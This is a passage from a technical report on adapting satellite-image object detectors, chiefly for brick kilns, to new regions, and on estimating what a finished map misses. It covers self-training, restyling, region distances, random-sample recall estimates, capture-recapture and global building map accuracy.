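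Restyling uses an image-translation network such as CycleGAN to repaint images from the old region in the colours and textures of the new one. The kilns should stay in place, so the human-drawn boxes remain valid and the detector can train on the repainted images. This suits a change of satellite or season better than a change in the kilns, because repainting a Zigzag kiln does not turn it into another type. The quality of the repainted images also matters: one method that Kay and colleagues rebuilt uses them, and its results varied between datasets because some kinds of image were harder to generate. Where objects differ mainly in size, as cars do between Germany and the United States, resizing the labelled objects is a simpler correction.

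### Training a detector on its own predictions

Self-training uses the detector's predictions in the new region as labels, called pseudo-labels. Most recent versions use two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student:

1. Train a detector on the old region's labelled images and copy it to make the teacher and the student.
2. Run the teacher on an unlabelled image from the new region and keep the boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.8. These boxes are the pseudo-labels.
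3. Alter the image strongly and train the student to find the same boxes in it. In the same step, train the student on images from the old region with their human labels.
4. Move the teacher slightly towards the student. Each of the teacher's weights becomes α × (teacher's weight) + (1 − α) × (student's weight), with α just below 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the teacher as the final detector.

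The student learns something new because its version of the image is harder than the teacher's. *Rethinking Pseudo Labels for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021), for example, only flips the teacher's images, but changes the colours of the student's images, blurs them and cuts out patches. Kay and colleagues measured the effect on Cityscapes, the German street images, with artificial fog as the new domain. The detector's AP50 was 59.1 without adaptation. With self-training, it was 52.6 when the student's images were only flipped and resized, 59.0 when their colours were also changed, and 63.1 when patches were erased as well.

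In the same experiments, adversarial alignment alone reached 61.7, self-training alone 63.7, and the two together 63.9. Kay and colleagues left alignment out of their method, ALDI++, because it made training unstable and added little.

Sometimes the old region's images are unavailable, for example because of their licence or because someone has downloaded only the trained detector. Source-free adaptation uses only that detector and the new region's unlabelled images. Deshmukh and colleagues list three source-free methods among the roughly sixty they classify, and *Deep Learning Based Domain Adaptation Methods in Remote Sensing* (2025), another survey, lists one for satellite and aerial images. The old images seem to matter a great deal in ordinary self-training. When Kay and colleagues removed them from step 3, AP50 fell from 64.5 to 59.3, almost exactly the score without adaptation. Source-free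 methods may lose less accuracy, but an agency that still has its labelled images should use them.

### How self-training can increase misses

Any kiln that the teacher misses or scores below the threshold counts as background in training, as missed kilns did in the kiln project's labelling loop. *Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training* (2019) gives the loss for one candidate box as

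L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where p is the student's score, and y is 1 if the candidate matches a pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. Training pushes the score up or down in proportion to y − p.

Suppose a tile has four kilns, the teacher and student start with the same scores, and the pseudo-label threshold is 0.8. The last column assumes that one training step changes each score's log-odds by y − p and that the scores don't affect each other.

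| Kiln | Score | Pseudo-label | Loss | Push (y − p) | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Kiln | 0.11 | +0.10 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.85 | Kiln | 0.16 | +0.15 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.60 | Background | 0.92 | −0.60 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.20 | Background | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.17 |

Kilns C and D produce 81% of the loss, so most of the training on these kilns lowers the scores of real kilns. At a map threshold of 0.5, a single step reduces recall from 0.75 to 0.50. When the teacher moves towards the student, it also scores C lower, so C is even less likely to get a pseudo-label in the next round.

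Some detectors make the problem worse through hard negative mining. Because almost all candidate boxes are background, these detectors train mainly on the background boxes with the highest loss, which would include the missed kiln C. *Self-Training and Adversarial Background Regularization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) finds that such missed objects harm training.

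### Remedies for missed pseudo-labels

The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives kiln C a correct label, and 0.15 gives D one too, but more fields and rooftops are then also labelled as kilns. *PseCo* (2022) notes that high thresholds keep the pseudo-labels precise but leave so few of them that background dominates training even more. The best threshold is also hard to guess. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* tried five thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 for its automatic labels and found no consistent pattern across datasets.

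A separate threshold for each class can help when the detector scores some classes lower than others. With a single threshold, a detector trained mostly on Zigzag kilns might assign pseudo-labels to few fixed-chimney kilns, and the student would become worse at finding them. Setting a lower threshold for fixed-chimney kilns requires at least a rough estimate of how common they are in the new region.

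Another option is to leave uncertain boxes out of training. *Improving Object Detection with Selective Self-supervised Self-training* (2020) trains a network to sort pseudo-boxes into positive, negative and ambiguous ones. The vehicle paper treats YOLO boxes scoring above 0.7 as vehicles and those below 0.3 as background, then trains a classifier on these clear cases to decide the rest. With these limits, the classifier would decide on kiln C, but kiln D would still count as background.

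*End-to-End Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Soft Teacher* (2021) keeps all the background boxes but weights each one by the teacher's confidence that it is background. In a simple version with a weight of 1 minus the teacher's score, the downward push on C shrinks from 0.60 to 0.24 and the push on D from 0.20 to 0.16. The 2019 paper on background regularization instead ignores background examples that might be objects. Fewer missed kilns are then treated as background, but the student learns less about the new region's fields and buildings.

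Soft labels remove the threshold. The student learns to match the teacher's score, so y is 0.60 for kiln C and the push starts at zero. If altering the image lowers the student's score for C to 0.40, training pushes it back up. In Kay and colleagues' fog experiments, soft labels gave an AP50 of 64.0 and hard labels gave 63.7, a difference within the variation between runs.

The teacher can also find more objects if it uses several images of the same scene. *Adaptive Self-Training for Object Detection* (2022) runs it on the original image and on copies that are flipped, resized, or both. The 2019 paper on automatic adaptation uses video, where a tracker finds faces that the detector missed in some frames. For satellite data, images from several passes over the same land might serve the same purpose.

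These remedies mostly help with objects the teacher partly recognises. A kiln that the teacher scores at 0.001 gets a soft label of 0.001 and a background weight of 0.999, so the student still learns to treat it as background.

### When most images contain no objects

Most adaptation methods assume that the unlabelled images contain plenty of objects, which is often untrue when mapping rare objects. In the Utah images used in the vehicle paper, only 15,631 of the 2,142,849 training images (0.7%) contain a vehicle. If a teacher model detected vehicles in half of the images that contain them and raised a false alarm in 1% of the empty ones, it would label about 7,800 images correctly and about 21,300 wrongly. Nearly three-quarters of the images with pseudo-labels would be false alarms.

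Google's Open Buildings project filtered its unlabelled images before training on them. *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's model, which finds buildings across Africa in images with 50-centimetre pixels. People labelled 1.75 million buildings, 1.67 million of them for training. The team also sampled 100 million unlabelled images from the continent, more than 90% of which contained no buildings. They used their best model so far to choose 8.7 million of these images, only about a ninth of them without buildings, and ran several rounds of self-training on them.

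Self-training raised mAP by 0.057, from about 0.60. Precision improved at high levels of recall in rural areas, towns, cities and settlements for displaced people. Soft labels were important, since hard labels brought no improvement in the team's informal tests. The first teacher missed buildings next to the black areas where a satellite image ends, because of errors in the human labels. The team blacked out random parts of the training images during self-training, and the student did not have this problem.

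The labelled, unlabelled and test images all came from Africa, so the 0.06 gain from self-training doesn't measure how much it would help a detector trained in Africa and used in South Asia. Filtering the images with the model probably also removed many in which it had missed every building. Mixup, which blends pairs of labelled training images, added 0.12 mAP without any new images.

Filtering would work poorly in a region where the detector finds few real objects, because in many of the chosen images every detection would be a false alarm. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) assume in *Instance-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection* that the new region's training images contain no objects. Ordinary alignment then matches the old region's objects with the new region's background, and every pseudo-label is a false alarm.

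Their method averages the features of the candidate boxes in each image to get a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class and for the background. From the new images it can calculate only a background prototype. Three additions to the training loss then guide adaptation:

1. Adversarial alignment makes the old and new background prototypes indistinguishable, leaving the objects out.
2. The direction from the background prototype to each object prototype has to be the same whether it starts from the old background or the new one.
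3. The similarities between the old region's prototypes have to stay close to those in a frozen detector trained only on the old images. This keeps the classes from blurring together.

The table gives the AP50, averaged over classes, for three changes of conditions. In each case, the training images from the new domain had no labels.

| Method | Simulated streets, day to night | Wildlife, visible light to infrared | Lung scans, new scanner |
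|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.7 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| Restyled images (CycleGAN) | 49.3 | 42.6 | 38.9 |
| Feature alignment (DAF) | 47.6 | 43.4 | 38.1 |
| Self-training (Adaptive Teacher) | 21.5 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 54.8 | 49.4 | 45.5 |

Self-training did badly in all three cases, while the new method gained 6 to 10 points. On the simulated streets, background alignment alone raised the score to 48.9, and the other two additions produced the rest of the gain.

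None of these tests moved a detector to a new geographic region. Every test image also contained at least one object, so the scores don't count false alarms on empty images, which would matter a great deal for a kiln map. The method does have one advantage for kiln mapping, because it can train on the many empty tiles people find when they search random tiles.

### Results on real changes of place

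Few studies have tested unsupervised adaptation of detectors on real changes of place. The vehicle paper tested it in Utah, using detectors trained in New Zealand or on DOTA, a public collection of aerial images. For wheat heads, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled images from the test sessions to the *WILDS* task. The vehicle scores are AP50 and the wheat scores are accuracy. The last column lists one score for each adaptation method.

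| Objects | Change of place | Detector | No adaptation | With unsupervised adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | New Zealand to Utah | Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 29.0, 36.2, 49.2 |
| Vehicles | New Zealand to Utah | YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 52.3, 56.0 |
| Vehicles | DOTA to Utah | Faster R-CNN | 52.5 | 34.8, 37.0, 42.4 |
| Vehicles | DOTA to Utah | YOLOv5 | 57.6 | 49.6, 60.8 |
| Wheat heads | New photo sessions | Same for all methods | 50.5 | 42.7, 49.3 |

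Adaptation improved the score in only one of the twelve cases, when CycleGAN-Turbo restyled the DOTA images. The drop to 49.3 on wheat is within the variation between runs, but most of the other losses are large. The scarcity of vehicles in the Utah images probably explains part of the vehicle results, but it can't explain the wheat results, because wheat images contain many wheat heads. Sagawa and colleagues used no image alterations on the wheat task, since some, such as cropping, can remove labelled objects. Colour changes would have kept the boxes valid, and the fog experiments suggest that colour changes matter, so the wheat test may underestimate self-training.

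Sagawa and colleagues found similar results on other geographic tasks. Every method that used unlabelled images did worse than ordinary training at predicting household wealth in new countries from satellite images. For classifying land use in satellite images from later years, the best self-training method raised accuracy in the worst-performing world region from 34.8% to 37.8%. Training with the true labels for the same images raised it to 58.7%.

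The most encouraging detection result is for fish in sonar video. Kay and colleagues used ALDI++ to adapt a detector from one river site, Kenai, to another, Channel. The adapted detector came within 0.9 AP50 points of one trained on labelled images from Channel. ALDI++ beat the next-best method by 0.6 points according to the paper's abstract and results, though its introduction gives 2.0. The unlabelled frames from Channel contained nearly six fish each on average, so the teacher had many objects to label.

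Simple labels can help when unlabelled images don't. The vehicle paper's own method needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each Utah image contains a vehicle. It trains an image generator on images from both regions, produces artificial Utah images with and without vehicles, and uses the generator's internal attention maps to locate the vehicles. Detectors trained on these artificial images scored 68.8 to 75.4 in Utah, compared with 53.1 to 63.2 for the same detectors trained only on New Zealand images. But the dataset's makers had already marked every vehicle, so the experiment doesn't show how much time yes-or-no labels would save.

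### Why published gains are often too large

Many papers report much larger gains than these, partly because they compare their methods with weak baselines. Adapted detectors usually train with strong image alterations and averaged weights. Neither needs images from the new domain, but the detectors used for comparison often lack both. When Kay and colleagues added them to the unadapted detector, its AP50 on the foggy streets rose by 7.2 points. Several published methods then did worse than the unadapted detector. On a benchmark for adapting from video-game images to real streets, all five published methods did worse than it, and only ALDI++ did better.

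Using a newer detector can help more than adapting an older one. In the same experiments, an unadapted detector built on ViTDet, a newer type of network, beat every adapted detector built on the older ResNet-50. Adaptation also helped less as the underlying detector improved.

The usual benchmarks are also much easier than moving to a new region. The foggy version of Cityscapes shows the same German streets with artificial fog, while differences between real street collections can be far larger. In the grid from Chakraborty and colleagues, a detector trained on Cityscapes had an mAP50:95 of 0.025 on BDD100K, a collection of American driving images, compared with 0.298 for one trained on BDD100K itself. (The paper's text reverses some training and test sets, but its table and abstract agree.) Chakraborty and colleagues argue that adaptation results mix up a detector's robustness with its gain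 from seeing the test domain. They tested only unadapted detectors, so their grid measures the gap but not how much of it adaptation could close.

Deshmukh and colleagues likewise conclude that reported gains depend on the benchmark. Their table of methods marks almost none as explicitly addressing recall.

Most studies also tune their methods with labels from the new domain, which an agency adapting without labels wouldn't have. Kay and colleagues say that all published work on adapting detectors does this, including their own, so the results are an upper bound. Sagawa and colleagues tuned on the separate validation domains of *WILDS*, which may be one reason they found so little benefit.

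The parts of these methods that hold up best are strong image alterations, averaged weights and a better starting network, none of which needs images from the new region. Self-training can add to their gains when the new images contain many objects and the teacher already finds most of them. But the kiln detector missed 88% of the kilns in Ahmedabad, and more than two-thirds of the pseudo-labels made from its detections there would be wrong.

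An agency also needs some labels from the new region to find out whether adaptation has helped. If it labels enough kilns for that test, it should also try training on some of them, since training on about 50 local kiln images recovered most of the lost F1 score in the Delhi experiment.

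## Estimating what a finished map has missed

The regions that most need a map usually have no labels, so a mapping project often has no test set for the region it is mapping. Before running the detector, the project can compare the region's images with the training images to judge how much performance is likely to fall. After making the map, the project can estimate the number of missed objects by searching a sample of the land or by comparing the map with an independent list.

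### Forecasting the loss before mapping

Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, propose a distance between regions called GeoSpOT and test how well it predicts the accuracy a model loses when it moves from one country to another. The calculation has three steps:

1. A pretrained network turns each image into features. A location encoder, another pretrained network, turns the image's latitude and longitude into numbers that reflect what the place is like.
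2. Each image from the training region gets a cost for pairing it with each image from the new region. In the simplest form, the cost is λ × (difference in features) + (1 − λ) × (difference in location), with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Optimal transport, a method for matching two collections as cheaply as possible, finds the pairing with the lowest average cost. That average is the distance between the regions.

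In an example with two training tiles, A and B, and two tiles from a new region, C and D, the dissimilarity is 0.1 between A and C, 0.3 between B and D, 0.6 between A and D, and 0.5 between B and C. Pairing A with C and B with D gives the lowest average dissimilarity, 0.2, which is the distance between the two sets of tiles. The distance is small because each new tile has a similar training tile.

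To test the distance, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on each country and compared it with the local model on the test images of each other country. This is close to the matched in-region comparison. They then checked whether country pairs with larger distances also had larger losses. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation, where 1 means the distance ranks all pairs in the same order as their losses.

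| What the distance uses | Flickr photographs, 62 countries | Satellite images, 25 countries | Photographs of everyday objects, 19 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on the globe | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Image features | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Location encoder (GeoCLIP) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Image features and GeoCLIP | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Distance on the globe was the worst predictor of the losses on almost every dataset, which fits the large losses between neighbouring hurricane zones in RWDS. For satellite images, the best predictor was GeoCLIP distance, which is easy to try because it needs only coordinates. It explained only 41% of the variation in the losses, which is enough to rank candidate regions roughly but far too little to forecast the recall in any one of them.

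The distance from Florence to Harvey is also the same as from Harvey to Florence, so it can't predict that a detector will transfer well in one direction and badly in the other, as GLIP did between those two hurricanes. All the models in the experiment classified images or text, so nobody measured how many objects a detector missed.

The distance may be more useful for deciding where to label next. Zhang and colleagues chose one, two or five training countries for each of three target countries, keeping the total at 2,000 training photographs. Choosing the countries by distance beat choosing them at random every time, and sometimes beat training on a sample from all the other countries. Before relying on the distance, a kiln project with four labelled regions could train a detector on each region, test it on all four, and check whether the distance tracks the loss in recall across the twelve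 pairs of different regions.

### The area of applicability

GeoSpOT compares whole regions, while *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) gives a method for judging whether a model's measured accuracy should still hold at each place. The places where it should hold make up the model's "area of applicability". The method was designed for models that predict a quantity, such as soil carbon, from a table of variables, such as temperature and rainfall.

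The method first puts all the variables on the same scale and multiplies each by its importance in the model. It then calculates a dissimilarity index (DI) for each new place:

DI = distance to the most similar training point / average distance between training points

The distances are between the values of the variables, not between places on the ground. In the paper's example, a place is 2.46 from its nearest training point, and training points are 2.29 apart on average, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. An index above 1 means that the place differs more from its nearest training point than two training points differ on average.

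A place is inside the area if its index is below a limit taken from the training data. To set the limit, the software calculates an index for each training point from the most similar training point in a different cross-validation fold. Meyer and Pebesma put the limit at the 95th percentile of these values. According to *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for checking spatial models, a later version uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.10 and 0.30, the limit would be 0.60.

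The limit and the area depend heavily on how the folds are chosen. With random folds, most training points have a very similar point in another fold, so the limit is low and the area is small. With whole regions as folds, the limit is higher and the area is larger, but the accuracy that applies inside the area is the lower figure from the leave-one-region-out test.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. Inside the area, the model's error differed from its cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, and outside it the error was considerably higher. Because the simulated quantity depended on climate in the same way everywhere, the test covers unfamiliar conditions but not places where familiar conditions produce a different value.

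A detector has no table of variables, but its features for each tile could be used instead. The main problem is that objects are small. A kiln 31 pixels across fills about 0.2% of a 640-pixel-wide tile, so an unfamiliar type of kiln among familiar fields would barely change the tile's features. A high index could show that the detector wasn't trained on similar land, but a low index would be weak evidence that it will find the kilns. The method is best used to mark the parts of a map where the leave-one-region-out score shouldn't be quoted.

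### What checking the boxes leaves unknown

Checking every box on a finished map gives its precision but not its recall. Patel and colleagues' checked map of five Indian states has 30,638 kilns, and the true number is that figure divided by the map's recall. It would be about 34,000 if recall were 0.9 and about 43,800 if recall were 0.7.

### Searching a random sample

The most dependable way to estimate recall is to keep the randomly chosen, fully searched tiles recommended earlier for labelling out of training, then calculate the share of the objects in them that are on the map.

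This costs less than it might seem. At the kiln project's labelling speed and the average density of its first four regions, finding 100 kilns takes about 930 km² and 8 hours. If 70 of the 100 are on the map, recall is 0.70, with a 95% interval of

±1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = ±0.09

A sample this size is too small to distinguish a recall of 0.70 from one of 0.75, but large enough to easily distinguish 0.70 from 0.90. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many kilns, which takes about 31 hours. Where kilns are as rare as they are around Ahmedabad, finding 100 means searching about 2,400 km², which takes about 20 hours. If the agency wants a separate recall for each state, it also needs a separate sample from each.

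The interval is a little too narrow because kilns in the same block tend to be found or missed together. If the sampled blocks have ten kilns each and results within a block have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens from 9 points to about 12. For the same number of kilns, sampling many small blocks therefore gives a narrower interval than sampling a few large ones.

Searchers can save time by treating areas differently according to how likely they are to contain objects. *Locating and measuring marine aquaculture production from space* (2024) did this for fish cages off the French Mediterranean coast. It divided the images into seven groups, assumed that the images of land contained no cages, and labelled some of the other groups completely but only a sample of the last one.

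In an invented example, a map has 600 confirmed kilns, all in 1,000 of a state's 10,000 tiles. People search those 1,000 tiles completely and find 100 more kilns. They also search 450 of the 9,000 tiles without detections, one in twenty, and find 5 kilns, which implies about 100 in all 9,000. The state then has about 800 kilns, and the map's recall is about 0.75. Most of the uncertainty comes from the tiles without detections. The count of 5 there could easily have been 2 or 11, so the recall could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.82.

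Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, use the detector itself to choose which tiles people label. A tile's chance of selection is proportional to the detector's count there. The estimated total is

detector's total × average of (true count / detector's count) over the sampled tiles

If the detector counted 700 kilns and the ratios of true count to detector count in five sampled tiles were 1.5, 1.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5, the average ratio would be 1.4 and the estimated total 980. The method also gives a confidence interval, so people can stop labelling once the interval is narrow enough. In tests on bird roosts in weather radar and damaged buildings in satellite images, a random sample needed 9 to 12 times as much labelling to reach the same accuracy.

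The bird test provides little evidence about missed objects, because people produced its reference counts by screening and correcting the detector's detections. Roosts that the detector never marked were probably missing from the reference too. The building test provides better evidence because people had labelled those buildings separately.

DISCount never selects a tile where the detector counted nothing, so its estimate leaves out any kilns there. Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every tile's count. Adding 0.05 to each of 10,000 tiles raises the detector's total from 700 to 1,200. If one of 100 sampled tiles had no detections but contains one kiln, its ratio of true count to adjusted count is 1 / 0.05 = 20, and that tile adds 240 kilns to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but one or two such tiles can change it a lot. Sampling tiles at random is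 safer when the detector may miss some kinds of kiln entirely.

An earlier method avoids the problem by using information that doesn't come from a detector, such as maps of artificial light at night, to choose images. *IS-COUNT* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used it to estimate the number of brick kilns in Bangladesh, among other things, and in some cases needed as little as 0.01% of the satellite images. Estimates like these give a total for a region but don't show where the missing kilns are.

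### Using an independent list

If someone has listed the objects in a region without using the detector, people can estimate recall by checking a sample of that list against the map. Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026), in *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, did this for a map of rooftop solar panels in France with 589,623 detections. To measure precision, they checked 18,023 detections by eye. To measure recall, they collected 13,847 installations from OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, and from their own search of aerial photographs. They left out installations that appeared after the photographs were taken, which no detector could have found.

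The map's precision was 0.82 and its recall was 0.61. The detector had reached a recall of 0.84 in its benchmark test, but the finished map had also been through several filtering steps. An agency should therefore measure recall on the finished map rather than on the detector's raw output.

Kasmi and colleagues used the two rates to correct the total:

corrected total = detected total × precision / recall

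The correction, applied separately in each of 93 areas, mostly French departments, raised the estimated capacity from 2.90 to 4.03 gigawatts. Using one national recall would have given too low a total. For example, if two districts have 100 confirmed kilns each and recalls of 0.8 and 0.4, their true totals are 125 and 250, or 375 together. Dividing the 200 confirmed kilns by the average recall of 0.6 gives only 333.

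They also give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected total, as a share of that total:

± z × √((1 − P) / (P × n_P) + (1 − R) / (R × n_R))

P is the precision measured on n_P checked detections, R is the recall measured on n_R listed objects, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If people have checked every box and deleted the wrong ones, as in the kiln project, only the second term remains. With 100 sampled kilns, the 95% interval for the total is ±13% if recall is 0.70 and ±27% if it is 0.34, so a detector with lower recall needs a larger sample to give an equally narrow interval.

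Kasmi and colleagues assumed the test-set recall of 0.96 when planning their sample and expected an uncertainty of about 10%. The median uncertainty was 16% because the map's recall was much lower. A sample for a new region is therefore better planned with a recall well below the in-region figure.

Official registers can be poor references. Nationally, the grid operator's register was within 3.3% of the corrected total, but it was missing capacity in 25 of the 93 areas, and in Corse-du-Sud it listed only 39% of the estimated capacity. If the team had treated the register as the truth, many real panels there would have counted as false alarms.

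Volunteer maps such as OpenStreetMap have gaps too. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compared Google's and Microsoft's building maps with OpenStreetMap in five cities. Agreement was high in Houston and Berlin, while Accra and Caracas may be under-represented. Poor agreement in a city doesn't show which map is missing buildings, because either could have gaps.

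### Two incomplete lists

An incomplete list of objects is enough to measure a map's recall, as long as the listed objects are no easier to detect than the others. Comparing the list with the map also gives an estimate of how many objects are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and statisticians use it to estimate how many people a census missed.

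Say a checked map has 700 kilns, a field survey has 800, and 560 kilns are on both. The map contains 560 of the 800 surveyed kilns, or 70%. If it also contains 70% of all kilns, there are 700 / 0.70 = 1,000 in total. In general,

estimated total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both

The lists together contain 700 + 800 − 560 = 940 different kilns, so about 60 are on neither. The Chapman version of the estimate, which adds 1 to each number and subtracts 1 at the end to reduce bias in small samples, also gives 1,000. Allowing only for chance, the total is between about 980 and 1,020.

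That narrow interval is misleading, because wrong assumptions can cause errors much larger than its width. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) lists the standard assumptions, which are that the population doesn't change between the two lists, each list picks up objects independently of the other, at least one list is equally likely to include any object, neither list contains duplicates or things that don't belong, and every match between the lists is found.

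Shared blind spots break these assumptions and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 600 large kilns and 400 small ones hidden among trees. The detector and the surveyors each find 90% of the large kilns and 40% of the small ones, independently of each other:

| | Real number | On the map | In the survey | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large kilns | 600 | 540 | 540 | 486 | 600 |
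| Hidden kilns | 400 | 160 | 160 | 64 | 400 |
| All together | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 550 | 891 |

Pooling the two kinds gives an estimate of 891 kilns and a recall of 0.79, but the map's real recall is 0.70. Both lists contain mostly large kilns, so they overlap more than they would if all kilns were equally easy to find. Estimating each kind separately gives the right answer, but only if people know what makes a kiln hard to find and can record it. Neither estimate includes kinds of kiln that both lists miss completely.

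Other mistakes push the estimate up. If people fail to recognise 28 of the 560 matches, perhaps because an address is wrong, the estimated total rises to about 1,050. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) notes that the usual method needs perfect matching to be unbiased, and proposes one that skips matching. False alarms on the map also raise the estimate, so people have to check the boxes before calculating it.

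The estimate is also too high if being on one list makes an object less likely to be on the other. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a case from computer-checked mathematics. Two programs extracted citations from the same material, one by label and one by name. People writing proofs usually need only one of the two, so the lists overlapped little and the estimated total was too high. A kiln survey would also overestimate the total if inspectors mainly visited places where the map showed nothing.

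The method can also help check how thoroughly people searched the random sample. If two people search the same tiles separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many kilns both missed.

### The kiln map against field surveys

Patel and colleagues compared their checked map with official kiln counts. The counts come from surveys done around 2022, and the satellite images are from early 2024.

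| Area | Survey | Kiln map | Map as share of survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 19,671 | 17,335 | 88% |
| West Bengal, 12 districts | 3,895 | 2,785 | 72% |
| Bihar, 5 districts | 1,680 | 1,260 | 75% |
| Around Delhi, 21 districts | 2,152 | 3,366 | 156% |

These percentages don't measure recall, because nobody matched individual kilns in the map to those in the survey. A kiln that the map missed and a kiln that the survey missed cancel out in the totals. In Barddhaman, a district of West Bengal, the map has 488 kilns and the survey 396. In the other eleven districts, the map has 1,202 fewer than the survey. So even if as many kilns matched as these counts allow, the map would lack at least 31% of the surveyed kilns in the twelve districts.

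Patel and colleagues say the detector may have missed those kilns, or the kilns may have disappeared before 2024. The second explanation applies only to kilns that left no visible remains, since the detector also marks closed kilns that are still visible.

Closed kilns can also make the map's recall look too high, because the Uttar Pradesh survey counted only operating kilns. If a state had 1,000 operating kilns and 100 closed but visible ones, a map that found 70% of each would have 770 kilns, or 77% of the survey count. The map's recall for operating kilns in Uttar Pradesh may therefore be lower than 88%.

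Patel and colleagues attribute the extra kilns around Delhi to construction since 2022. Construction seems unlikely to explain all of them, because the map has 377 kilns in Bulandshahr district and the survey has 96. The survey may have left out closed or unlicensed kilns. Regulators shut down kilns without permits around Delhi in 2017, and some of those may still be visible. Checking the extra sites in 2022 images would show how many are new.

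Most of the excess, 996 of 1,214 kilns, is in eight districts of Uttar Pradesh. The state's own survey covered them at about the same time, so comparing the two surveys there would show whether they counted the same things.

The map's district counts also correlate strongly with the surveys' counts, at 0.94 in Uttar Pradesh and 0.84 in West Bengal. This shows that the map can identify districts with many kilns, but it doesn't show that the map is complete. A map with exactly half of the kilns in every district would have a correlation of 1.

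The Uttar Pradesh survey lists an address for each kiln, but Patel and colleagues did not convert the addresses into map positions because they wanted to avoid placing kilns wrongly. One could estimate the map's recall to within about 6 percentage points by locating 200 randomly chosen kilns by hand and checking whether the map includes them. Older images would help show whether a kiln absent from the map was missed or had been demolished.

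### How accurate are global building maps?

Buildings have better reference data than kilns. In *Global Building Area Estimation Products*, Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues (2026) tested four global maps against 1.49 million buildings that people had outlined in satellite images with 0.45-metre pixels. Two of the maps, TEMPO and the European Commission's Global Human Settlement Layer (GHSL), estimate how much of each grid cell is built up. The other two, the Global Building Atlas (GBA) and Overture, contain building outlines.

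The table gives R² and the net difference for each continent except Europe, which the reference data don't cover. R² measures how well a map reproduces the differences in building area between grid cells about 77 metres wide. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value below 0 is worse than giving every cell the average. The net difference compares the map's total building area with the labelled total.

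| Continent | TEMPO R² | Net | GBA R² | Net | Overture R² | Net | GHSL R² | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.76 | +14% | 0.72 | +2% | 0.62 | +0.4% | −0.37 | +131% |
| Asia | 0.77 | −11% | 0.70 | −21% | 0.57 | −37% | 0.59 | +10% |
| North America | 0.90 | −3% | 0.89 | −4% | 0.88 | −5% | 0.48 | +41% |
| Oceania | 0.86 | −3% | 0.81 | −5% | 0.83 | −5% | 0.42 | +20% |
| South America | 0.89 | −8% | 0.92 | +2% | 0.85 | −13% | 0.73 | +8% |

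TEMPO, GBA and Overture are less accurate in Africa and Asia. GHSL has its worst result in Africa, but its R² in Asia is higher than in North America or Oceania, so Lahrichi and colleagues' conclusion that all four maps are less accurate in Africa and Asia doesn't fully hold for GHSL.

The study doesn't report missed and false building area separately. Overture's total for Africa is within 0.4% of the labelled total, but its R² there is only 0.62, so its large overestimates and underestimates must nearly cancel out.

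The worldwide figures can partly separate missing building area from excess building area. Besides the net difference, Lahrichi and colleagues report the absolute error, which adds up the sizes of the errors in all cells, so that errors in different cells don't cancel. Subtracting the net difference from the absolute error and halving the result gives the shortfall in cells where the map shows too little building area. Adding the two and halving the result gives the excess in cells where it shows too much. All figures below are shares of the labelled building area.

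| Map | Net difference | Absolute error | Shortfall | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | −7% | 34% | 21% | 14% |
| GBA | −12% | 34% | 23% | 11% |
| Overture | −20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| GHSL | +24% | 78% | 27% | 51% |

GHSL shows 24% too much building area overall, but falls short by 27% of the labelled area in some cells. The other maps overshoot by less, but all four lack at least a fifth of the area in the cells where they are too low. Missed and false buildings can also cancel out within a cell, so the area actually missed may be larger than these figures.

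Some of the disagreement between the maps and the labels is not map error. The labelled images date from 2010 to 2020 and TEMPO's map from 2023, so buildings added after the images were taken count as excess. Where the satellite images were taken at an angle, the labels include walls as well as roofs, which makes the maps' totals appear too low. Lahrichi and colleagues give no absolute error by continent, so the same calculation isn't possible for Africa or Asia alone.

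Using two of these maps for a capture-recapture estimate would be a mistake. Overture combines OpenStreetMap with other building datasets, GBA adds outlines from OpenStreetMap, Google and Microsoft to its own, and TEMPO's developers trained it on Google's data and Overture. Buildings missing from the shared sources are likely to be missing from several of the maps, so the estimate would be too low.

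### A score threshold for each region

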